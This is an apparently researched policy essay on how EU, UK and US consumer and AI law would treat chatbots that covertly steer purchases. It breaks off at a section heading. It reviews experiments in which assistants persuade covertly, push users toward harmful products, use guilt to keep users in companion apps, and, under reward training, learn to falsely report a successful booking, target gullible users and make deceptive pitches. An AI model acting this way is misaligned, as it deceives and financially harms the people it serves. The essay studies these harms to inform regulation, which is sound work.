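# Rules against covert AI manipulation that costs consumers money: duties and limits for developers and deployers

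## How AI systems influence purchases, and which laws already apply

An AI system covertly manipulates consumers when it influences their decisions by bypassing or exploiting their judgment, without their noticing the influence. Consumer protection law becomes relevant when this causes economic harm, such as when a customer overpays, buys an unwanted product, falls into debt or spends hours getting out of a contract.

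Selling has always involved influence, and most of it is harmless because buyers can see it. Customers know why a shopkeeper praises the expensive coffee machine, so they give the praise less weight. Long before chatbots, web designers got around this caution with dark patterns, which are interface designs that deceive or push people into choices they would not otherwise make. Examples include countdown clocks that restart and grey cancel buttons on a grey background. A conversational system can also tailor its replies to what customers tell it about their wants, budget and worries. Conversations are harder for regulators to inspect than web pages, because each one is different and usually nobody else sees it.

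### Three settings

In the simplest case, a shop runs its own sales assistant, an AI system that talks to consumers and recommends or sells products. Amazon added one called Rufus to its shopping app in 2024. The customer knows whose assistant it is but cannot see the goal that the shop or its supplier set for it, which might be an accurate answer, a completed sale or the highest revenue per conversation.

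General assistants that carry advertising are newer. OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would put ads on the free tier of ChatGPT, and it began testing them in the United States in February. The ads reached 31 European countries in late August and appear only on the Free and Go plans, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026). OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put annual ad revenue at $1 billion at the end of August, extrapolated from current sales. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* has since reported 83 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers, up from 20,000 advertisers in late August. OpenAI's chief financial officer more recently put annualized revenue at $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion just after the Cyber Monday sales of 30 November, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says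 ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). The $3 billion figure extrapolates a seasonal peak to a full year, so $2 billion is the safer guide. Amazon also buys ChatGPT ads, although it competes with OpenAI for the same shoppers, according to Scanlon's *Amazon is buying ChatGPT ads while blocking OpenAI crawlers* (2026).

OpenAI's system chooses advertisements based on the current conversation and, depending on the country and the user's settings, on the person's wider use of ChatGPT. The company labels the advertisements, keeps them separate from the answers and promises that advertising "does not influence the answers ChatGPT provides". If that promise holds, these are ordinary advertisements, though unusually well targeted, and the labels mean they are not covert. It would be a problem if payments influenced the answers themselves.

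Goutbeek (2026), in *Who profits when AI earns your trust?*, a paper for the European Policy Centre think tank, argues that advertising creates pressure in that direction because it makes a system's power to shift preferences commercially valuable. He writes that Facebook's early promises of user control weakened as its advertising income grew. The paper is mainly about people who use chatbots for emotional support, and its argument is a forecast based on the history of social media. It does not show that OpenAI has broken its promise, but it does explain why a drafter might want a rule in place of the promise, particularly as OpenAI also plans to explore "more native ways" for businesses to interact with consumers inside ChatGPT.

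A buying agent chooses products and concludes contracts on the consumer's behalf. A leading case concerns Comet, a buying agent from the AI search company Perplexity. Amazon obtained a preliminary injunction against it, but a US federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, vacated the order in August 2026. According to the law firm William Fry in Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), the court treated the person giving the agent its instructions as the one accessing Amazon's systems under the US computer-fraud statute, at least on the record before it. *Consumers want AI to help them shop, but not to take over* (Sandle, 2026) reports European research in which people were comfortable with shopping advice from AI, but most were not ready to give an agent control of their money. Such attitudes can change fast once a product is convenient. The DRCF's *Protecting people and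 businesses in an agentic economy* (2026) sets out how existing law applies to personal AI agents. It was issued in October 2026 by the four UK regulators that coordinate digital regulation through the DRCF.

### One sale and the companies behind it

Suppose a phone company sells mobile plans through an assistant on its website. A software firm built the assistant and sells it under the firm's own name to phone companies, insurers and energy suppliers. The software firm rents the underlying language model from a large AI company.

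Each of these businesses has a legal label that carries duties. The large AI company is the model developer, which trains the general-purpose model that others build products on. The software firm is the provider, which the EU AI Act defines as anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under their own name. The phone company is the deployer under the same Act because it uses the system under its own authority in a professional activity. It is also the trader, the term in EU consumer law for a business dealing with consumers.

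One business can have several of these roles. For ChatGPT, OpenAI is both model developer and provider, and it is also a trader towards its own users. Companies that advertise on ChatGPT are traders too. A person at home who asks ChatGPT about mobile plans is not a deployer, because the AI Act's definition excludes personal, non-professional use.

The phone company offers two plans with the same data allowance, network and contract terms, one at €16 a month and the other at €20. Each year 200,000 customers choose one of the two through the assistant. When the assistant doesn't steer them, 20% choose the more expensive plan, out of haste or because they like its name. When it steers them covertly, 45% do. It can do this without lying, for example by bringing up the €20 plan just after a customer mentions a bad experience with a cheap provider, and mentioning the €16 plan only to customers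 who ask. This can happen without anyone at the phone company ordering it, if the software firm tuned the assistant to raise revenue and steering did so.

The arithmetic is short:

- Without steering, 40,000 customers take the €20 plan. With steering, 90,000 do.
- The steering therefore moves 50,000 customers, each of whom pays €4 a month, or €48 a year, for nothing.
- Together they lose €2.4 million over a year.

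The plans are identical, so the whole price difference is a loss to the customer. Real cases will be messier because the more expensive product usually offers something extra, but two features of the example will still apply. First, people make bad choices even without manipulation (the 40,000 also overpay, by a total of €1.92 million a year), so a high share of poor purchases proves little unless it is compared with the share under neutral conditions. Second, the comparison shows how many customers were steered, but not which ones. Steering accounts for 50,000 of the 90,000 customers on the €20 plan, and nothing in their bills distinguishes them from the other 40,000.

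### The laws in force and the one on the table

Four laws and one proposed law matter most here. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the EU AI Act has prohibited marketing or using AI systems that materially distort people's behaviour through manipulative techniques or by exploiting certain vulnerabilities, where this causes significant harm or is likely to. *European Digital Compliance* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) lists the EU's Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to its digital rules, among the year's AI developments. The Omnibus has been finalised, so citations of the Act should use the current consolidated text. EU consumer authorities today apply the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, through 27 national versions. It forbids misleading and aggressive practices, and more generally any practice that falls short of professional diligence and causes material distortion, which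 means impairing people's ability to decide so much that they make a "transactional decision" they would not otherwise have made. That term covers buying, paying for, keeping, cancelling and using a product. The Digital Fairness Act, which the European Commission proposed on 11 November 2026 as COM(2026) 1100, would replace the directive with a regulation, but the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, must first agree on a text. In the United States, section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it, and the wording is broad enough to cover a chatbot without amendment. The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 contains a ban on unfair commercial practices that is descended from the EU directive and has been in force since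 April 2025. Under it, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can decide for itself that a business has broken consumer law, where it previously had to go to court.

### The Digital Fairness Act

The proposal grew out of the Digital Fairness Fitness Check, a review that the Commission began in 2022 and published in October 2024. The reviewers examined how three directives, on unfair practices, consumer rights and unfair contract terms, had worked from 2017 to 2023. According to the explanatory memorandum to the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), they found that all three remain necessary but leave gaps and legal uncertainty that significantly affect consumers and businesses, and that diverging national interpretations make matters worse. The unfair practices directive, adopted in 2005, predates personalised offers, influencer marketing, digital subscriptions and in-app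 purchases. A public consultation followed the review and closed on 24 October 2025, according to the European Parliament's *Digital Fairness Act*, a summary of the file written before the proposal was published.

The Commission's text moves the substance of the old directive into a regulation, which applies directly in every member state, and adds a chapter of new duties, Chapter III, titled "Digital fairness". The official reason for using a regulation is uniformity. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) finds a more important reason in the recitals: the Commission wants to pursue some cross-border infringements itself, and it can enforce only rules that apply directly. Two companion proposals would reform cooperation between the Commission and national consumer authorities (COM(2026) 1120) and simplify existing consumer rules (COM(2026) 1110).

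Despite its name, the Digital Fairness Act would also govern offline sales. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, call the name a misnomer and would prefer "Unfair Commercial Practices Regulation". They have a point, and the breadth is useful for AI systems because the general rules would bind the phone company in the same way whether a clerk or an AI assistant sells the plan. The list of practices banned outright would have 62 entries, and these bans would apply without proof that anyone was influenced or harmed. Dolejš, in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, counts ten dark patterns on the list, including creating an impression of scarcity and presenting a refusal as the wrong choice.

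These are the parts that bear most on AI systems that sell, advise or buy:

| Part of the proposal | What it would do | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Article 3 | Count continued use of a service as a transactional decision | Sibony and colleagues |
| Article 5 | Keep the general ban on unfair practices, and make any breach of Chapter III unfair in itself | EU Internet Law & Policy Blog |
| Article 10 | Forbid any trader to run an online interface that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers; let the Commission add dark patterns to the list of outright bans | EU Internet Law & Policy Blog |
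| Articles 12 and 13 | Restrict advertising and pricing based on profiling, mainly to protect minors and vulnerable consumers and to keep sensitive data out of advertising | EU Internet Law & Policy Blog |
| Articles 26 and 27 | Set rules for software that concludes contracts for consumers | Legal 500 |
| Article 29 | Forbid conduct that undermines compliance with Chapter III | Sibony and colleagues |

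Of the proposal's articles, Article 10 would change the most for the phone company. The EU's Digital Services Act already has a rule in nearly the same words, but it binds only online platforms and excludes practices that the 2005 directive covers. A phone company selling its own plans is not a platform. Article 10 would extend the rule to every trader with an online interface, and a chat window on a website presumably counts as one. The Commission's impact assessment had favoured a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities, but Article 12 does not contain it, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog.

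The rules would apply 12 months after the Act enters into force, which the blog describes as short for redesigning interfaces across the whole consumer internet. Parliament and Council have not yet taken positions. If they agreed in the second half of 2027, which would be quick for a text of this size, the new duties would apply from the second half of 2028. The 2005 directive continues to apply until then.

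### Why two bodies of law apply to one conversation

The AI Act is structured like product-safety law. It sets requirements for AI systems and duties for the businesses that make and use them, whether or not anything is for sale. Unfair-practices law governs how a business treats consumers, whatever tools it uses. The AI Act expressly leaves consumer law in place, so both can apply to the same conversation when the assistant persuades a customer to buy the €20 plan. The two laws use different tests, and different authorities often enforce them.

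Consumer law and the AI Act each have a weakness that the other partly covers. A consumer authority can act directly against the phone company, and it has to show only that the practice was likely to distort customers' choices, not how the model works. But the phone company may have bought the assistant ready-made and be unable to see or change what the software firm tuned it to do. Under the AI Act, an authority can act against the software firm, even though that firm doesn't sell the mobile plans. But it then has to show significant harm, and €48 a year per customer may not be enough. Under either law, it is hard to reach the model developer, which is two steps removed from the sale.

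The two laws also define their terms differently. The Digital Fairness Act defines an "automated system" as software that can take decisions with legal effect without human intervention. Dolejš points out that this definition is not tied to the AI Act's definition of an AI system, so it could cover a simple reordering tool that follows fixed rules. An assistant that only recommends a plan and leaves the customer to sign up would be an AI system under the AI Act but not an automated system under the Digital Fairness Act.

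The United Kingdom and the United States at federal level have no counterpart to Article 5 of the AI Act. The CMA or the FTC would have to rely solely on the law on business conduct and act against the software firm for its part in the phone company's selling.

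## What experiments show about AI steering people's spending

The mobile-plan example assumed that covert steering raises the share of customers on the €20 plan from 20% to 45%. Several research teams have tested such steering with real people and working chatbots, and measured effects of about 14 to 34 percentage points. The assumed 25 points is therefore realistic for a laboratory. It is less clear whether a phone company would see an effect that large, because none of the participants spent their own money.

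### Sponsored books

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 American eBook readers to pick one book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles with an average price of $7.40 (*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*). The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored, so sponsored books were on average no better or worse than the rest, and a reader unaffected by the promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

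One group used an ordinary search page. The other four talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models of the time, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The groups differed in how the system promoted the sponsored books:

| Group | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
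| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

To measure detection, the researchers asked participants afterwards whether the system had favoured any books and, if so, which ones. The detection score is the share of the books a participant named that were sponsored, or zero if the participant reported no bias.

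The abstract compares 61.2% with the search page's 22.4%, nearly a threefold difference. The comparison with the neutral chatbot is more useful to rule-makers, because that chatbot also showed sponsored books first and differed only in having no instruction to persuade. Compared with the neutral chatbot, persuasion added 34 percentage points and hidden persuasion added 14. Moving from a search page to a neutral chatbot made no significant difference. The risk therefore comes much more from the goal a company gives the assistant than from the chat format.

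Hiding the persuasion reduced the chatbot's effect by more than half. A seller has little reason to do so, since only 22% of participants reported any bias when the chatbot didn't try to hide its persuasion, compared with 15% when it did.

In the transcripts, the models praised sponsored books almost every time and wrote an average of 67 more words about them than about other books. Praise did not predict who would choose a sponsored book, but people were more likely to choose one when the model attached warnings to the other books or described them flatly. This is a correlation, because the models chose their own techniques. The models rarely made things up, and did so only 3 percentage points more often for sponsored books than for the others, so a ban on false statements would have caught very little of this steering.

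Labels and warnings reduced the effect by 6 points, which could be chance. Given the standard errors, the true change could be anywhere from a drop of about 12 points to a rise of 1, so the experiment does not prove that labels are useless. The labelled group also took part about two weeks after the unlabelled one. The experiment was a harder test of labels than ChatGPT's advertisements currently are, because the model itself argued for the labelled book, whereas OpenAI says it keeps advertisements separate from ChatGPT's answers.

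There is less evidence that people lost anything. Participants could swap their book for $1, and between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant difference between groups. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots created real conviction. I am wary of that reading because there is a simpler one. About two-thirds of participants preferred a dollar to a book that cost $7.40 on average, so most may not have wanted their book much, whichever group they were in.

 

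Most of them evidently did not care much which book they had chosen, and people with weak preferences are easy to move. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 points in the three persuasion groups, or roughly one keeper in seven. It hardly changed in the search group. (The researchers later found that they could not deliver the books and paid out the retail price instead, but everyone had expected real books while choosing.)

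### When people notice the steering

*Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier and simpler test with 528 people in the United Kingdom. Participants spent ten minutes with a shopping assistant based on GPT-4 and then made a hypothetical choice between two novels by Haruki Murakami. The researchers instructed the assistant to favour *Norwegian Wood* with some participants and *Kafka on the Shore* with the others, and told it not to lie.

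The share choosing a given novel differed by 36 percentage points between the two groups. This figure is not directly comparable with those from the eBook experiment, because this experiment had no neutral group. If neutral advice would have produced a share between those of the two groups, the two steering effects add up to 36 points, an average of 18 each.

In the paper's experiment, 61% of participants noticed the steering, and nearly all of them could tell which of the two books the assistant favoured. The researchers had made the steering easier to notice by telling participants that the assistant served a seller who preferred to sell some books over others, and by offering a bonus for correct answers about the steering. With only two books, the bias was also fairly plain, since the assistant mentioned the favoured one about 15 times per conversation and the other about 9 times.

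The steering still clearly affected people who noticed it, though somewhat less than those who did not. A company could therefore escape a rule that covers only covert influence by being slightly more obvious, and still sell more of the favoured product.

Ordinary users probably notice less than these participants did. According to the summary in *LLMAdBench* (2026), the 179 people in a study by Tang and colleagues (2025) often failed to recognise personalised advertisements inside chatbot answers and sometimes preferred the answers with undisclosed advertising.

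### Steering towards worse products

In both book experiments, the promoted product was about as good as the alternatives. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an assistant could move people towards products that were bad for them. The researchers recruited 233 people through WeChat and Prolific. About half made financial decisions, which involved choosing a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medication and an online clothes shop. The rest dealt with emotional dilemmas.

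Each financial decision had one option that fitted the stated needs and budget, and three harmful ones. One harmful option resembled a scam, with attractive terms and hardly any reviews. Another was over budget and had features the buyer did not need. The third looked cheap but required a subscription that eventually pushed the total over budget. Participants rated all four options, talked to an assistant for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

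A neutral assistant tried to help. A manipulative one, also based on GPT-4o, had a secret points system: 100 points for moving the person to a particular harmful option, 50 for another harmful option and none for the good one. Both had the participant's personality test results. In 61.4% of decisions, people who talked to the manipulative assistant switched to a harmful option, against 28.3% with the neutral one. (The abstract gives 62.3% and 35.8%, but the reported effect size fits the lower pair.)

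These switches include moves from one harmful option to another, so they overstate how many people gave up a good choice. Moves towards the best option are easier to interpret. They occurred in 31.7% of decisions with the neutral assistant, but in only 5.3% with the manipulative one. Much of the damage therefore occurred because people who began with a poor choice did not get the advice that would have improved it. The phone company's customers lose out similarly when the assistant fails to mention the €16 plan.

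A third group talked to an assistant that had the same secret goal plus a list of established psychological tactics. This assistant did about as well as the one without the list, at 59.6%. With fewer than 40 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference, but the list was clearly not necessary, so a seller could build such a system without a psychologist.

Few participants objected. In open comments, 13% of those who used the simpler manipulative assistant for financial decisions mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 29% of those who used the one with the list and none in the neutral group. The researchers did not ask about motives directly, so more people may have been suspicious. About 87% called the simpler manipulative assistant helpful.

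The harm in this experiment is more serious than in the book studies, but it is also imaginary. The products had no brand names, the needs and budgets belonged to a fictional user, and nobody paid for anything. The main comparison also counts each person's three decisions separately, so the results are less certain than they would be if every decision came from a different person.

### Keeping people in a conversation

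Time spent in an app can lead to spending through subscriptions, advertising and in-app purchases. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) looked at what happens when someone tries to leave an AI companion, a chatbot that a company markets as a friend or partner.

The researchers first audited six companion apps. They had GPT-4o play the user, chat briefly and say goodbye, 200 times per app. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used emotional pressure, such as guilt about leaving early or a hint of something the user would miss. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellness and belongs to a public benefit corporation, produced no such replies, which shows that a companion app can operate without them. The audit cannot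 show whether the other companies designed these replies or their models learned them in training.

The researchers had 1,161 adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then send a farewell. Some received a polite goodbye, and others received one of five manipulative replies taken from the audit. The most effective reply was a hook, "before you go, I want to say one more thing". People who got it sent 3.60 further messages and stayed 98 seconds on average, compared with 0.23 messages and 16 seconds after the polite goodbye. People who got the other four replies stayed for 42 to 63 seconds.

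People stayed because the hook made them curious, or because some of the pushier replies made them angry enough to answer back, not because they were enjoying themselves. In a sample of conversations that continued, three-quarters of the participants repeated that they wanted to leave. The hook worked again in a second experiment with 1,160 people, and it worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, though paid participants may be more polite to a chatbot than people at home.

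Most people can recognise these tactics in writing. In a survey of 1,137 adults, respondents rated all five replies as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. Yet the hook, the most effective of the five, made them no more likely to say they would quit the app or warn others about it. Companies can therefore use it with little fear of losing customers, which weakens the argument that market pressure will stop them.

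Users lost about 80 seconds per goodbye, and the experiments did not measure spending. Only 12% to 23% of conversations in the earlier chat records the researchers examined contained a goodbye. The proposed Digital Fairness Act would count continued use as a transactional decision, so the result would give an authority direct evidence that a single sentence can change such a decision, though not that consumers lose much when it does.

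### From the laboratory to real shops

Some features of these experiments probably exaggerate the effect of steering. Salvi and colleagues asked participants not to look up the books elsewhere, whereas a phone customer can open a comparison site in another tab. Werner and colleagues made everyone talk to the assistant for ten minutes, but many real customers would have left. People are also likely to take more care over a two-year contract than over a free eBook. Investment tasks have not solved this problem, because the $1,000 that participants divided up in Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) was hypothetical.

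Other features of the experiments probably make the effect look too small. Researchers chose at random which eBooks the chatbots promoted, but a real seller can promote whatever suits each customer, or whatever that customer is least able to judge. Each experiment covered a single sitting, while people may use the same assistant for years and come to trust it. Nobody knows which set of differences matters more, and the answer may well vary by product.

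The experiments also leave out some ways of steering. For example, an assistant can ask only about the feature on which the favoured product does best, then give an honest recommendation based on the answer. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) tests this with simulated shoppers and makes no claim about real consumers' welfare. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a larger study of 1,035 people in the United States and the United Kingdom, included assistants with hidden commercial incentives but measured changes in belief, not purchases.

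Field data would settle much of this, but very little is public. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) reports experiments at an online retailer with more than a million observations. It measures outcomes including sales, the share of visits that end in a purchase and the value of the shopping cart. All of these can rise because customers found what they wanted or because the system misled them. *Straight to the Product* (2026) shows what shoppers do, using browsing records and assistant conversations from people who agreed to share them, but it includes no experiment.

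In the missing study, a shop would randomly assign customers to a neutral assistant or one tuned for revenue, then compare what they paid, returned and cancelled. Shops are well placed to run this simple study because they already test website changes this way, but they have little reason to publish the result.

For now, the evidence supports cases under EU consumer law better than cases under the AI Act. The experiments show that steering can change choices, which is the main question under consumer law. None has measured a financial loss to a real customer, so they do little to prove the significant harm that the AI Act requires.

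### How a system learns to manipulate without instructions

In the purchase experiments, the researchers told the chatbots what to promote. A company can end up with a similar system without giving any such instruction. Suppose the software firm tunes the phone company's assistant to raise revenue:

1. The firm chooses a score, such as monthly revenue per customer.
2. The assistant gives varied replies to customers in similar situations. By chance, some replies mention the €16 plan immediately and others leave it out.
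3. The training software compares the scores and adjusts the model so that replies like the high-scoring ones become more likely.
4. The cycle repeats, and small advantages accumulate.

In the example, steering raises the average monthly payment from €16.80 to €17.80. The training software receives only that one-euro increase, so explaining a useful feature and leaving out the cheaper plan have the same effect on the model if they earn the same amount. False claims also become more common if they raise sales and customers cannot check them in time.

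Customer approval has the same weakness as a score. Williams, Carroll and colleagues demonstrated this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already gone through safety training. They rewarded it for a thumbs-up from users simulated by other language models. In one task, the model tried to book a trip, but the booking tool failed, which the user could not see. Users disliked hearing about errors, and within a few rounds of training the model was telling them that the booking had succeeded.

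The researchers also found that a model can learn to single out susceptible people. In a task where users discussed personal problems, 2% of the simulated users were gullible and approved when the chatbot encouraged harmful behaviour. The model learned to encourage those users and continued to behave properly with everyone else.

A hypothetical example shows why this happens. Suppose honest advice gets a thumbs-up from 80% of all users, while flattery gets one from 95% of the gullible 2% and from 30% of the others. Flattering everyone would cut average approval from 80% to 31%, but flattering only the gullible users would raise it to 80.3%. Training rewards even this tiny gain, and an inspector who samples a few dozen conversations will probably see nothing wrong. Williams and colleagues did not test this targeting on purchases, though the arithmetic would be the same.

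Their attempts to fix the problem had mixed results. Adding safety examples to the training data did little, even when these made up three-quarters of it. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked better and stopped the lies about bookings. But the assistant then began talking users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This also avoided the bad rating and is harder to recognise as manipulation.

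In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) later applied the idea to sales. They had two small open models write pitches for electronics sold on Amazon. Simulated customers compared two pitches for the same product, and the researchers trained each model on the winning ones. The simpler of their two training methods minimises L = −E[log π(m | a)], where a is the product description, m is the winning pitch and π is the probability the model gives that pitch. This makes the winning pitch more likely next time, and the formula has no term for whether the pitch is true. The other method also trained the models to predict what the customers thought of each pitch.

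According to the abstract, a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The method that produced the 14.0% rise had a sales figure of 5.9%, meaning that the trained model's win rate in direct comparisons with its untrained version was 5.9 percentage points above an even split. No sales took place. The share of pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more in every thousand. Repeated checks of the untrained model's pitches gave rates from 1.76% to 2.54%, so this increase would be weak evidence by itself.

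The more convincing evidence is that misrepresentation rose on average in all eight combinations of model, training method and type of simulated customer, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. In the clearest case it rose from 2.44% to 3.58%, well outside the variation between checks. For one of the models, misrepresentation rose in some runs while sales performance hardly improved, so a company could get the deception without the extra revenue. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't include the material.

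El and Zou also showed pitches from one trained model to real people, who preferred them to the untrained model's pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons. This suggests that training on simulated customers can produce pitches that appeal to real ones, but it does not show that the false claims made the pitches appealing. No one has yet published a test in which a model trained on real purchases became more deceptive towards real customers.

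El and Zou acknowledge that real customers might even correct the problem, because they know things that simulated customers do not and can punish invented claims. Someone who expected a silicone case and received a plastic one can return it, which would lower a score that counts returns. But a customer of the phone company who pays €4 a month too much for an identical plan may never find out, and so would have no reason to complain and lower the assistant's score.

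## Deciding which influence to forbid

A rule against manipulation has to cover more than lies, or it would miss the steering in the mobile-plan example, but it can't cover all influence, because that would outlaw selling. Scholars and legislators have drawn the line between the two in different places.

Six cases help to compare their definitions. In each one, an assistant talks to a customer about mobile plans:

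- True argument: the customer travels to Switzerland every month, and the assistant correctly explains that a more expensive plan with Swiss roaming would save her money.
- Unlabelled sponsorship: a general assistant recommends the phone company's plan because the company paid for the recommendation, and does not mention the payment.
- Invented scarcity: the assistant says that a discount ends tonight, although it does not.
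- Well-timed scarcity: the discount really does end tonight, but the assistant mentions the deadline only to customers who seem stressed.
- Flattery: the assistant praises the customer's questions and then suggests the premium plan, without saying anything false.
- Learned steering: the software firm tunes the assistant for revenue and it stops mentioning the €16 plan, though nobody at either company wanted that.

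### Definitions from philosophy and computer science

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence that subverts a person's conscious decision-making. Cohen (2023) adopts this definition in *Regulating Manipulative Artificial Intelligence* and explains that hiddenness matters because people can take an attempt to influence them into account only if they can see it. Coercion is different because its victims know what is happening but have no acceptable alternative.

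A rule that uses this test has to specify what must be hidden. Cohen discusses the philosopher Radim Bělohrad's distinction between hidden content and hidden intent. An image that flashes on a screen for a millisecond is hidden content. When a tobacco company pays influencers to feature cigarettes in their posts, followers see the cigarettes but not the intention behind them. Bělohrad holds that hidden intention is what makes influence manipulative. His view works well for unlabelled sponsorship but less well for a shop's own assistant, because everyone knows that a shop wants to sell. The stressed customers don't know how the assistant selects whom to tell about the deadline. A rule based on hiddenness should therefore cover hidden methods as well as hidden intentions.

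Another approach is to test whether the influence exploits a weakness in how someone makes decisions, such as tiredness, anxiety or inattention. Cohen considers this the particular danger of AI, because machine learning can find one person's weaknesses and tailor an appeal to them. She cites a Facebook Australia sales document, leaked in 2017, that advertised the company's ability to infer when young users felt stressed or anxious. Facebook denied targeting people this way. Exploitation alone would be a poor test, and Cohen does not use it that way. An app that helps people stop smoking may rely on peer pressure and emotional appeals, but its users know this and want the same result.

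*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) identifies four criteria for characterizing manipulation. A system has an incentive to change someone's behaviour if doing so would raise its training score. It has intent, in the paper's sense, if it behaves as if it were following a plan to bring about that change. The influence is covert if the person does not know how the system is influencing them, and harmful if it leaves them worse off. The paper's own definition of manipulation requires incentive, intent and covertness, but not harm.

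With "as if" in the rule, nobody has to settle whether software can want anything or prove that an employee wanted the steering. Suppose the software firm trains two versions of the assistant. In one, both plans earn the same score, and the assistant mentions both. In the other, the €20 plan earns a higher score, and the assistant doesn't mention the €16 plan. The second version behaves as if it were pursuing revenue at the customer's expense. But only the software firm can easily run this comparison.

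A philosophical definition of manipulation can reasonably leave out harm. Cohen argues that even well-meant manipulation wrongs people, because it stops them from pursuing their own goals. But a law about consumers' money has less reason to forbid hidden influence that saves them money, so it has to require some measure of loss, either in its definition of manipulation or as a separate condition.

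### The elements of Article 5(1)(a)

Two of the four bans in the European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, concerned manipulation. One covered subliminal techniques and the other the exploitation of certain vulnerable groups, and both required actual or likely physical or psychological harm. They would have missed all six cases. The European Parliament had manipulative and deceptive techniques added, along with economic harm and effects that nobody intended, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. An authority that relies on Article 5(1)(a) now has to establish five things:

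1. Technique: the AI system uses a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique.
2. Objective or effect: the technique aims to distort people's behaviour materially, or does so without that aim.
3. Appreciable impairment: it noticeably reduces their ability to make an informed decision.
4. Changed decision: they decide something they would not otherwise have decided.
5. Harm: the decision causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

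The authority must also show a plausible causal link from the technique to the distorted decision, and from that decision to the harm. If any element is missing, the prohibition does not apply, even if the technique is unpleasant.

The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* explain how the Commission interprets each element of the prohibition. They came out on 4 February 2025, two days after the prohibition took effect. They are not binding, and the Court of Justice has the final say on how the Act is interpreted, according to the Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025). They also predate the Digital Omnibus, which added new prohibited practices to Article 5 in July 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page by AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator.

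The European Commission interprets subliminal techniques as those that work outside conscious awareness. Some of its examples, such as images too brief to see and sounds too quiet to hear, could hardly occur in a text chat. But the list also includes misdirection, which draws attention to one thing so that people overlook another. Cohen had doubted that misdirection counts as subliminal. Her example is an airline website that preselects a paid seat and puts the free option in small print, which travellers can read if they look for it. She also notes that the threshold of awareness differs between people and shifts with tiredness or hunger, so a technique may be subliminal for one customer and obvious to another. An authority could try to treat the missing €16 plan as misdirection, but it would do better to rely on the other two techniques.

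Purposefully manipulative techniques matter most for sales assistants. The European Commission defines them as techniques that are designed to influence behaviour, or objectively aim to, in a way that undermines a person's autonomy. They typically exploit cognitive biases, psychological vulnerabilities or someone's situation. For example, a system might use an individual's personal data to write highly persuasive messages. Recital 29, one of the introductory paragraphs that explain the Act, extends the prohibition to techniques that people notice but cannot control or resist.

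Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information with the aim or effect of deceiving people. If a chatbot makes something up by accident, the Commission might not count this as deception, provided that the company has warned users of the system's limits, built in safeguards and kept it out of sensitive fields such as health. An assistant that once gives the wrong end date for a discount would probably qualify for this exception, but one that regularly gives too early a date would not, especially if the early deadlines raise sales.

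The Commission's account of an informed decision is unexpectedly helpful to consumers because it requires that people understand the relevant information, including their options and the AI system's possible effects on their behaviour. Customers who never hear of the €16 plan do not know their options. The phone company could reply that its website lists both plans, and an authority would then have to show that customers who use the assistant rarely look at the list.

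An authority need only show that the assistant was likely to change customers' decisions, not that it changed a particular customer's decision. The Commission takes this standard from unfair-practices law, and it accepts scientific knowledge and data about real users as evidence. The book experiments would therefore be some evidence, but a test of the phone company's own assistant would be much stronger.

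### Why nobody has to intend harm

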